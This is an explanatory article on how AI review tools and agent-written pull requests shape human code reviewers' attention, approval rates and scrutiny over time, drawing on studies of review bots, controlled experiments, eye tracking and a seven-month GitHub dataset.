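# How working with AI review tools changes human reviewers' habits and judgement over time

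## How code review works and where AI tools enter it

In code review, developers read a colleague's change to a program before it joins the shared code. On many teams, a language model now writes the change, explains it to the reviewer, or comments on it. Reviewers' habits can shift over weeks of working this way. They may read some files less closely or approve changes sooner, and they may stop learning about the codebase from reviewing.

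AI enters code review in two different ways. An AI tool may review code alongside a person, or a person may review code that an AI system wrote. One change can involve both, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) trace code review to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator took a small group through the code in a meeting. Later research found that people spotted most defects while reading alone beforehand, which made the meeting hard to justify. Open-source projects moved review to mailing lists, and after GitHub launched in 2008, the pull request became the usual form.

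### One pull request from opening to merge

A pull request is a proposed change that an author opens for review before anyone merges it into the codebase. For example, an online shop might have a function that looks up discounts and returns zero for an expired code. A developer changes it to return null (no value) instead, so that the checkout page can show a message. She edits two files, describes what she changed and why, and opens the pull request. She picks a reviewer, or the platform suggests one.

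The reviewer opens the diff, which shows the old and new lines together, and can comment on any line. He happens to remember that the invoice module subtracts the discount from the total and will fail if the discount is null. He writes this beside the changed line and requests changes, which on many projects blocks the merge. The author fixes the invoice module, uploads a new version and replies to the comment. The reviewer looks again and approves the change, and the author merges it.

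A silent approval is a review in which the reviewer approves a change without writing anything. A substantive review contains at least one comment written by a person. Researchers like this distinction because they can count both kinds in a project's records, but it is only a rough guide to care because a reviewer can read closely and write nothing, or read carelessly and still comment.

### What teams want from review

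Most people would say the purpose of code review is to catch defects like the invoice bug. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) tested this at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the leading motive, and 78% of the programmers put it among their three main reasons. But just as many listed improvements unrelated to correctness, such as readability or removing dead code.

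Reasons that concern the team more than the code ranked lower. About 38% put knowledge transfer, in which authors and reviewers learn from each other, in their top three, and all but one of the interviewees brought it up without being asked. The same share chose team awareness; one developer added his team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear of his change. About 27% chose shared ownership, meaning that more than one person knows each part of the code well enough to look after it.

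Only 14% of the comments were about defects, compared with 29% about code improvements. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition, and only five concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird argue that so few comments concern defects because finding them requires more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and understanding is what reviewers most often lack. Among the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. To understand a change better, reviewers read its description or try to run the code, and 20% to 40% of the time they talk to the author in person.

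These figures come from one company and one review tool more than a decade ago, so the exact shares may well have changed. Only 12 of the 570 comments concerned knowledge transfer, even though many programmers gave it as a reason for reviewing. A reviewer who learns how discounts work by reading the change has no reason to write that down. This matters for AI because comment counts could stay the same even if reviewers stopped learning this way.

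### Where AI enters

AI tools first enter the process when the change is written. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and may open pull requests itself. AI-authored code is code that such an agent wrote wholly or mostly, whoever submits it. In the shop example, the developer might have typed one sentence about expired discounts and received both edited files. She may then know little more about them than her reviewer does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also connects AI-assisted writing with a growing number of pull requests, which leaves less time to review each one.

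An author can also run an AI review privately and fix the problems it finds before opening the pull request. Newman and colleagues recommend that organisations require this step. The reviewer then sees fewer of the small errors that might have prompted a closer look.

Once the pull request is open, an AI reviewer, which is a language-model tool, can post comments alongside those of human reviewers, often before any person does. At the large company where Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers, 93% had seen a bot post review comments. An AI reviewer's acceptance rate is the share of its comments that people act on. Human reviewers also use AI to draft their own comments. Among the 996 developers who described how they used AI for review, 46% generated comments and posted a selection, 39% edited them before posting, and 23% let the tool post them unedited. This makes the records researchers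 use less reliable, since a comment that a model drafted and a person posted may count as human.

The most common use in that survey, at 79%, was to understand the pull request and guide the review. Developers asked for summaries or line-by-line walkthroughs, or asked specific questions about likely problems. These uses help with understanding the change, which Bacchelli and Bird found to be the main difficulty in reviewing. Reading an explanation may not give a reviewer the same understanding as working out the change themselves.

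Practices differ most sharply over approval. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that humans must not review the code, while guidelines from Debian (a volunteer-run operating system) and OWASP (a software security organisation) require human review of every pull request. Kamalı and colleagues propose a middle course, in which specialised agents prepare and review the change and people make the decisions at fixed checkpoints. Their design would also use AI to choose the reviewer and to draw lessons from finished reviews.

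### Reading the diff or exploring the project

AI reviewers differ in how much of the code they see. The simplest kind passes the changed lines to a language model, perhaps with a little surrounding text, and posts the output. For the discount change, the model receives a function that now returns null and a checkout page that handles null correctly. The failure is in the invoice module, which is not in the diff, so the model cannot find it. At best, it can warn that other parts of the program may call the same function.

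An agent works in a loop. It reads the diff, searches the project for every place that uses the function, opens the invoice module, perhaps runs a test that produces an invoice with an expired code, and then comments on what it found. This is much closer to how people review code. One programmer in Bacchelli and Bird's survey pointed out that even a small change in unfamiliar code can require a reviewer to read far beyond the change itself.

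A tool that can explore the whole project may still miss the relevant code. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who works in a repository of some 22,000 to 25,000 projects and doubted that AI could find how a particular project had solved a problem before. The difference between the two designs matters most to the human reviewer when the tool posts no comments. The lack of comments is some evidence about the invoice module if the tool explored the project, but none if it read only the diff. The reviewer can judge how strong that evidence is only if the tool lists what it opened and ran.

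### Terms for what happens to the reviewer

In research on people who work with automated systems, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the AI reviewer marks the discount change as safe, and the human reviewer approves it without checking what else uses the function. This can happen on the first day with a new tool. Kamalı and colleagues list automation bias among the open problems of AI-assisted review.

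Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right. For example, a reviewer who used to verify the tool's security comments stops doing so after three months without an error. Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated, and it does not depend on trusting any tool. After sixty harmless updates to outside libraries, a reviewer opens the next one and scrolls straight to the approve button. The two may be hard to tell apart in a project's records, because both can appear just as faster approvals.

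Checking an AI tool's comments less often can be reasonable. Trust calibration means adjusting reliance on a tool to match how often it is right. A well-calibrated reviewer might accept the tool's comments on missing null checks, because those have proved correct, but test every claim about timing errors, because those have not. A reviewer who verifies fewer comments after a year may have grown complacent or may have learned when the tool is reliable. Telling these apart requires knowing the tool's error rate.

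Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. For example, a reviewer who has let an agent trace function calls for two years might miss the invoice bug when the agent is unavailable.

### What earlier automation did to review

Automation was changing code review before language models took part in it. Continuous integration (CI) services build the program and run its tests on each proposed change. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) examined 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, then the platform's most popular CI service, and found that people discussed pull requests less afterwards. A fall in the number of updates to the pull requests could not explain this, so developers were apparently doing the same amount of work with less discussion.

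Reviewers can discuss less but discuss better, and some developers describe it that way. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time of Merged Pull Requests*, a 2023 study, collected 578 remarks from developers about CI and review. Of these, 335 described an influence and 87 denied one. Only 25 mentioned better focus, for instance on logic, security or design, whereas 139 concerned automation itself. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that a successful build was more likely to draw new people into the review. One participant in the 2023 study said that their team doesn't start reviewing until the tests have passed, so an automated result can affect when people start reviewing as well as how much they write.

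Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, studied bots that post comments, which makes theirs the closer precedent. Nearly all the bots in their sample reported test coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. The researchers followed 1,466 open-source projects for a year before and a year after adoption, leaving out the month around it, and fitted a model of this form to each monthly measure:

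outcome = α + β · (months elapsed) + γ · (bot present) + δ · (months since adoption) + controls

Here γ is the jump when the bot arrives and δ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards. For the logarithm of human comments on merged pull requests, γ was +0.018 and δ was −0.003. Comments therefore rose by roughly 2% at adoption, then fell by about 0.3% a month relative to the earlier trend. At those rates, the initial rise is gone after about six months, and by the end of the year there are slightly fewer comments than there would have been without the bot. Wessel and colleagues suggest that contributors discussed the bot's feedback at first because it was unfamiliar. The number of merged pull requests also grew, and merging took longer.

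Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues extended the work in *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) by analysing 1,194 projects and interviewing 12 developers. The interviewees said bot comments made the state of a contribution easier to see and gave maintainers more confidence to merge. They also said contributors responded to the bot by changing their code without talking to a maintainer.

These findings don't transfer directly to AI reviewers, because a coverage bot reports a measurement and doesn't assess whether the logic is right. The changes in discussion were also small, and not every project followed the overall pattern. Comments increased at CakePHP, one of two projects that Wessel and colleagues had examined first. The number of comments also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

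The two coefficients illustrate why the length of observation matters. Someone who had looked only at the weeks after adoption would have concluded that bots make people talk more. An effect in a single review is comparatively easy to measure. A researcher can put a known fault, called a seeded defect, in a piece of code, show AI comments to half the participants, and count who finds it. A habit that builds up over months is harder to detect because there may be no single review that looks wrong. Each approval comes a little sooner than the last, and each seems reasonable given how the previous ones turned out. Detecting such a habit takes a longitudinal study, which measures the same people, teams or projects repeatedly. The study must also be able to separate a change in the reviewer from changes in the code and the tool over the same months.

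## How an AI-written review directs a reviewer's attention

Suppose an AI reviewer has already commented on the discount change when the human reviewer opens it. A summary appears at the top of the page, and three comments beside the changed lines suggest adding a test for expired codes, giving the function a clearer name, and removing a repeated check on the checkout page. All three are correct, but none mentions the invoice module, where the serious problem is.

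### What the reviewer reads and what he skips

Reviewers normally begin with the changed code, the tests and the issue that prompted the change, according to Kamalı and colleagues. With an AI-written review, the reviewer probably begins with the AI's summary because it comes first on the page, so he reads a description of the change before the change itself. He then goes to the first comment and reads the lines around it to see whether the comment is right. That question is much narrower than whether the change is safe, and he can usually answer it from a few lines. For example, he agrees that a test is missing, leaves the comment in place and moves on to the next.

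After the third comment he has read most of the changed lines, but he read them to check the comments. Nothing on the page points him to the invoice bug, so whether he finds it depends on what he does next. Kamalı and colleagues point out that review tools generally don't show which other parts of a program a change affects, so reviewers rely on intuition and incomplete knowledge. If he had started with the code, he might have wondered what else calls the function. After dealing with three valid comments, he may feel that he has already done a review.

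How much it matters that an AI review directs a reviewer's attention depends on what the review leaves out. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI comments on agent instruction files, the text files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Formatting made up 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones, while missing content made up 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones. The study also ran three AI reviewers, with access to the full repository, on 446 pull requests where people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of those concerns, and the three together raised 6.9%.

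Instruction files are mostly prose and have no tests that can fail, so AI reviewers may well do better on ordinary code. The score also leaves out useful comments that no person had made. But on instruction files, a reviewer who looked only where the AI commented would miss nearly everything colleagues would have raised.

### The experiment with 29 developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers keep searching once they have an AI review. The 29 participants averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. The researchers asked each to review three small programs in Java or Python, one under each of three conditions.

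In the first condition, participants got no AI review. In the second, they got a review that ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote from a one-line prompt and the program's code. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that correctly identified every seeded defect, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that it was automatically generated. This condition imitated a much better tool than any available at the time. Participants saw the comments in their code editor and could keep, reword or delete them and add their own.

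The researchers planted 48 defects across 12 programs (six programs, each written in both languages). Most of the defects made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, overly long methods or documentation that didn't match the code. The others affected what the program did, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. The researchers avoided defects that would crash the program, since an author would normally catch those before asking for a review. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition.

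| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Researchers' correct review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of seeded defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
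| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. (The means in the table give 81%, so the higher figure is presumably an average of each review's percentage.) Many of the issues were valid, if minor, so the high rate alone isn't evidence of bias.

The better evidence is that reviewers given ChatGPT's review found no more of the seeded defects than when they worked without one. Their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the defects in both conditions, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% on average. If reviewers had searched the rest of the code as thoroughly as they did in the manual condition, the total should have been higher, unless ChatGPT happened to find the same defects that people find most easily. Reviewers did keep searching, but after subtracting the supplied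 issues, they added only 4.7 issues per review to ChatGPT's list and 5.6 to the researchers' list, compared with 7.7 when they started from nothing.

Tufano and colleagues also conclude that reviewers focused mainly on the places where the supplied review had comments. A typical reviewer commented on about the same number of lines in every condition, but reviewers who started from the same AI review tended to choose the same lines. For the Java number converter, three reviewers working without a supplied review found a total of eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found only three such issues. When a team assigns two people to a change, the second person therefore adds less if both start from the same comments.

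Part of this overlap is automatic, because two reviewers who each keep the same seven AI comments will share those lines even if both read the whole program. The experiment recorded where people commented and what they did in the editor, but it didn't track their eyes. The small number of extra seeded defects reviewers found is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap that they searched less.

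The additional issues were also less severe. Two developers who had not taken part in the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the seeded defects 2.2, other issues found by manual reviewers 1.8, and other issues found by ChatGPT 1.6. So reviewers with ChatGPT's help reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement), although for just 5% of the issues did one give a 1 and the other a 3.

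The AI reviews didn't save time either. The averages in the table suggest that they made reviewing slower, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even when all the supplied comments were correct, reviewers had to read them, understand them and check them against the code. Reviewers' confidence barely changed. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of possible issues does little to help a reviewer understand the program, which is probably what confidence depends on.

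### How far the result carries

This result is about tools from 2024. ChatGPT received one program and a short prompt, whereas many current AI reviewers explore the whole project and run code. They would probably find more of the seeded defects, so reviewers who followed their comments would miss fewer. The third condition gives some idea of what happens with a better tool. Reviewers again concentrated on the marked places and saved no time, but their final reviews usually contained all the seeded defects because the tool had supplied them.

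The sample is also small. In the statistical model, the ChatGPT review's estimated effect on the chance of finding a seeded defect was close to zero (a coefficient of −0.004), but with a standard error of 0.351, the review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds. Participants reviewed complete programs that were short and unfamiliar, whereas most reviewers at work read a change to a codebase they know.

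Each participant also did at most two reviews with AI comments. A one-session experiment like this shows that the comments draw reviewers' attention, but not that this becomes a lasting habit. Participants had no time to learn how often the tool was right, and Tufano and colleagues say that longer studies should give developers time to do so. With more experience, a reviewer might learn to search beyond the comments or stop searching altogether. The next section covers changes over months.

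No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer tools. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which benchmarks current review agents, still cites the original as a reason not to over-trust AI reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and calibration among people who review AI-authored code.

### Human comments and eye tracking

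An older experiment suggests that comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review code and showed some of them an existing comment about a bug, to test whether it would make them look for similar bugs and overlook others. The comments helped reviewers find bugs of a kind they would otherwise have overlooked, and reviewers were no less likely to find other kinds.

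This seems to conflict with Tufano and colleagues' result, but the reviewers were in different situations. A colleague's comment adds to a review that everybody knows is unfinished, so the reviewer has more reason to keep looking. ChatGPT supplied what looked like a finished review, with as many as 14 issues, and participants edited it into their own. If this difference explains the results, an AI reviewer that posts one or two specific comments may distract people less than one that posts a full report, but neither experiment compared the two.

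The position of code on the page can have a similar effect, even without comments. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed changes with the files in different orders. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file was among the first they inspected. Attention seems to decline during a review, so comments that determine what someone reads first may also determine what they read carefully.

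Eye tracking can measure reviewers' attention more directly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the gaze of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some segments to an AI tool. Each segment was labelled for some participants but not for others, so the code itself could not explain a difference in gaze. The experiment tests whether a mark on the screen changes how people read, although reviewing apparently AI-written code differs from reviewing code with AI comments.

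The label made participants look at the code for longer. On one 25-line segment they spent about 15 extra seconds, a 60% increase, while on very short segments the difference was negligible. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between stops, since short jumps indicate line-by-line reading and long ones indicate skimming. The label made no clear difference to the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had spent longer on it. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more faults, so the extra time may or may not have been useful.

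The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used this prompt in their review. Some treated it as documentation. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. This resembles checking code against an AI comment, because the text beside the code determines what the reviewer checks for. The reviewer can confirm that the code matches the prompt without asking whether the request was sensible.

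Some developers of review tools now try to direct reviewers' attention deliberately. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which selects the parts of a large diff that most need a person's scrutiny. On a benchmark of 298 diffs, 208 of which contained a known problem, it was 3.3 times as good at locating defects as a basic AI reviewer. Its precision and recall were still modest, so it marked some harmless code and missed some defects. It could help a reviewer who has ten minutes for a huge change and would otherwise read only the first few files, but it could do harm if a reviewer with time to read everything reads only the marked parts.

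### AI comments first or on request at WirelessCar

One possible remedy is to let reviewers decide when to see the AI's opinion. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried this at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an assistant that could search the diff, the project's code and the written requirements. In Mode A, the assistant produced a summary and a list of possible concerns before the reviewer started. In Mode B, it responded only when the reviewer asked a question. The researchers made Mode B passive partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighted lines can draw reviewers away from other code.

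Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests from the company, one in each mode, and the researchers rotated which pull request went with which mode. Four of the developers belonged to the team that owned the code. The researchers observed the sessions and interviewed everyone afterwards.

Most participants preferred Mode A, though their preference depended on the change. They liked it for large pull requests and unfamiliar code, where it gave them an overview they would otherwise have had to piece together. Several thought it would suit newcomers to a team. One would use it for small, low-risk changes and let the AI do most of the work, and another thought it would help most on teams where people skim a change and approve it. Those who favoured Mode B did so for code they already knew well or reviews they wanted full control over.

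These preferences are a little worrying given the attention findings. Developers most want the AI to go first when they don't know the code, which is also when they are least able to notice what it has left out. One participant in Mode A said, "It feels like I might get a bit colored" by the suggestions, and feared missing something else. Others were less concerned, and one estimated that a team that misses ten issues today might miss two with such a tool.

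The experiment doesn't show which of them was right, because it measured preferences, not the number of defects people found in each mode. The researchers were also in the room and sometimes helped participants rephrase their questions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) call the design semi-controlled and its findings promising directions rather than definitive practices. Khojah and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their participants' accounts of how thoroughly they had read did not match the recordings.

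### Does reading the code first help?

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. The best evidence on this comes from fields other than software.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as a sign of disease in the chest. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then change their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it in 71% of cases and the second group in 65%.

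The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. A finding just above that level got a red triangle and one just below it did not, though the AI's confidence in the two was nearly the same. Radiologists in the first group were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it. In the second group, the difference was 11 points. The second group had mostly decided before they saw any triangles, so the 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the flag's influence than the 24 points. The influence was strongest on findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Among flagged findings that were critical, the first group reported 67% and the second reported 65%.

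Deciding first protected independent judgement and didn't take noticeably longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and they kept their original diagnosis in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. This was a drawback, because the AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%). The group that saw the AI's assessment from the start reached 91%. On the findings with the clearest right answers, this group did slightly better when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, although the second difference could be due to chance.

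Earlier experiments with non-experts gave mixed results on how much the order matters. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found less reliance on wrong AI advice when people answered first, one that found a marginal gain in performance, and one that found no difference. People who make an independent judgement first still give weight to the advice they then receive. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants' final estimates lay on average about halfway between their independent estimate and the AI's. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether its advice would improve their own or make it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

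Whether the reviewer sees the AI's output first could matter more in code review than in radiology. The radiologists had to answer the same 33 questions about every image, so the AI could influence their answers but not which questions they considered. A code reviewer has no such list, so reading the AI's comments first can also shape which questions the reviewer considers, and the reviewer may never ask about the invoice module. Reading the code first gives the reviewer a chance to think of it.

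Code reviewers may also find it easier than the radiologists did to use advice that comes late. A radiologist who accepts the AI's correction has to admit that their earlier answer was wrong, whereas a comment about a file the code reviewer never opened doesn't usually contradict anything they have written. This is only a guess, since these experiments did not test it on code.

One WirelessCar developer proposed a compromise in which the assistant first summarises what the code does, the developer looks for issues alone, and he then asks the assistant whether there are any others. This keeps the overview that participants valued and delays the list of concerns, but the summary could still influence the developer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's ratings more when they came before the customers' own reviews than when they came after. The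 customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. Rating a product is very different from judging code, but a reviewer who reads in a summary of the discount change that expired codes are "now handled correctly" might be less likely to check the invoices.

Many AI reviewers comment before any person starts reviewing, so a team that wants people to search first would have to hide the AI's comments until the reviewer has submitted something. If the author ran the AI review privately, as one WirelessCar participant also suggested, the reviewer wouldn't see the comments either, though he might still search less if he knew that an AI had already checked the code. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes checklists and occasional alternative analyses of the code to interrupt a run of easy confirmations. For the discount change, a checklist item about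 what else calls the function would send the reviewer to the invoice module even if he had read the AI's comments first.

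## How approval and scrutiny change as reviewers gain experience

The best evidence about changes over months comes from people reviewing code written by coding agents, rather than people reviewing with an AI tool. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code on GitHub from January to July 2025. The reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience. It is much harder to establish whether they also read less carefully.

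### 400 reviewers over seven months

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Yu and colleagues used only projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users, a rough sign of popularity), where 2,494 people had reviewed work by GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor or Claude Code. They kept the 400 who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. This group had submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person, and 52 people had submitted 50 or more.

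The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the early half with the late half. They also sorted the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, from reviewers' earliest to their latest.

| Measure | Comparison | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approve | First and last decile | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last decile | 11.2% | 5.6% |
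| Inline comments per review (mean) | First and last decile | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review (mean) | First and last decile | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Hours from opening to review (median) | Halves | 3.9 | 13.5 |

The two approval comparisons measure the same trend. Approval rates average 29.3% across the first five deciles and 36.7% across the last five, almost exactly the figures for the two halves, so the 14.5-point gap between the first and last deciles isn't a second, larger effect. Yu and colleagues also report change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but the decile figures imply rates closer to 9% and 7%.

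The average rise in approval is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001), but it is small compared with the differences between reviewers, at only a quarter of the standard deviation across them. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up on agents early. Someone who reviewed four bad pull requests from an agent and then refused to review more would never have reached ten. The 400 reviewers worked on projects that kept using agents, presumably because the results were good enough, so their trust may have been better justified than the average reviewer's would be.

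### One pull request can produce several reviews

An approval rate of about 30% seems low for reviewers said to approve code with little scrutiny, probably because Yu and colleagues counted every review submitted. On GitHub, a reviewer submits each review as an approval, a request for changes or a plain comment. A pull request that receives two rounds of comments and then an approval therefore contributes three reviews, only one of which is an approval.

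The approval rate, meaning the share of submitted reviews that are approvals, can rise even if reviewers eventually approve the same share of pull requests. Suppose a reviewer handles ten pull requests in spring and ten in summer, and eventually approves them all. In spring, each takes two rounds of comments and then an approval, so he submits 30 reviews, 10 of them approvals, for a rate of 33%. In summer, each takes one round of comments, so he submits 20 reviews and the rate is 50%. He may have stopped looking for problems after the first round, or the agent may have needed less correction.

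Approval rates are even harder to interpret for agents' pull requests because reviewers use comments to give the agent instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied comments in AIDev as a form of human oversight. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises its finding that people often steered or supervised the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers who learn to put all their instructions into one comment would submit fewer comment reviews, so their approval rate would rise without any change in how carefully they read.

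This way of counting may also affect the delay. Yu and colleagues measured the time from when a pull request was opened to when the review was submitted, so a third-round review has a longer delay than a first-round one even if the reviewer responded promptly each time. The delay also includes time when nobody was looking at the code. The researchers suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or put routine agent work last, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

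Following each pull request from opening to merge would avoid most of these problems. The researcher could then report what share of pull requests people approved in the first round and how many comments they made before approving.

### Calendar time, size, human authors and several agents

Yu and colleagues conclude that approval rises because reviewers gain experience. Improvements in the agents' code could also explain the rise, since all four of the agents that the researchers analysed separately received updates in 2025. In that case, approval would rise with the date, however many reviews a person had done. To separate the two explanations, the researchers fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from both the date and the number of earlier reviews. They could do this for 343 people, but not for the 52 who had never approved anything or the 5 who had always approved.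 The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date.

This control is weaker than it seems, because experience and the date increase together. Someone who reviews one agent pull request every Monday does her tenth review in the tenth week, so no model can separate the effects of experience and date on her approvals. Only people who review at irregular intervals help distinguish the two, and a typical person in the sample had just 17 reviews. The coefficients are also hard to compare if one is per review and the other per day, since 0.007 a day adds up to about 0.6 over three months.

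Even a clean separation wouldn't show that the change was in the reviewer rather than the code. Teams learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them. A reviewer who also writes the agent's instructions may therefore receive better code at his thirtieth review than at his third, even if the agent is the same. The model's estimate of the effect of experience would include that improvement in the code.

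Yu and colleagues also checked whether later pull requests were smaller and therefore easier to approve. The median number of changed lines stayed about the same, but size is a crude guide to difficulty. The discount change, for example, edited only two files, and its serious fault was in a third file that it didn't edit.

The researchers' most informative control was a set of 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 points higher. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen.

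This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether agents had earned reviewers' trust or reviewers had become careless only with agents. The comparison also uses monthly totals, and only 26 of the 728 people who had reviewed both human and agent work had enough agent reviews in both periods for a comparison within the same person. Approvals of human work may have fallen because teams gave agents the simple tasks and left people the difficult ones, which take more rounds of review.

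The comparison between agents is less clear. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Only Copilot's 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Among people who had reviewed at least two agents, approval rose by an average of roughly 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, because one agent's improvement would raise approval only for that agent, but several agents could have improved at once. The comparison uses 75 reviewer-agent pairs, almost none of which allow a direct comparison of two agents for the same reviewer.

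### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserve more trust, which is trust calibration. A growing backlog may have led them to approve work when in doubt. Or, after a run of good experiences, they may have begun to inspect less without deciding to. The researchers call this last one habituation, though it also fits the definition of automation complacency, since it depends on the agent having usually been right.

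They favour habituation, possibly made worse by workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates because reviewers also wrote fewer comments. In their view, reviewers who had only learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. Comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates had risen (a correlation of −0.556). Those whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before.

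The argument depends on the claim that justified trust leaves inspection unchanged, and a simple calculation suggests that it doesn't. Suppose a missed defect costs the team 120 minutes to trace and repair later, and a close inspection takes 15 minutes and always finds the defect. Inspection is then worthwhile when:

probability of a defect × 120 minutes > 15 minutes

If one change in five has a defect, skipping the inspection loses 24 minutes on average, more than the 15 minutes an inspection takes, so the reviewer should inspect. If the agent improves and only one change in twenty has a defect, skipping loses 6 minutes on average, so inspecting takes 9 minutes more than it saves. Inspecting saves time only when more than 12.5% of changes have defects. A rational reviewer who correctly notices the improvement would therefore inspect less, just as a complacent one would.

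A drop in comments doesn't show that reviewers are inspecting less closely either, because the changes may contain fewer defects. A reviewer who reads 100 changes closely and comments on every defect writes 20 comments when the defect rate is 20% and 5 when it is 5%.

Suppose the defect rate stayed at 20% and the reviewer stopped inspecting anyway, because nothing had gone wrong lately. He saves 15 minutes per change but loses the team 24, leaving it 9 minutes worse off. With a true rate of 5%, the same behaviour would have left the team 9 minutes better off. The project's records would show more approvals and fewer comments in both cases. A researcher needs the defect rate to tell the two cases apart, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. They suggest that effort fell by more than rational updating would justify, but without that measure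 nobody can work out how large a fall was justified.

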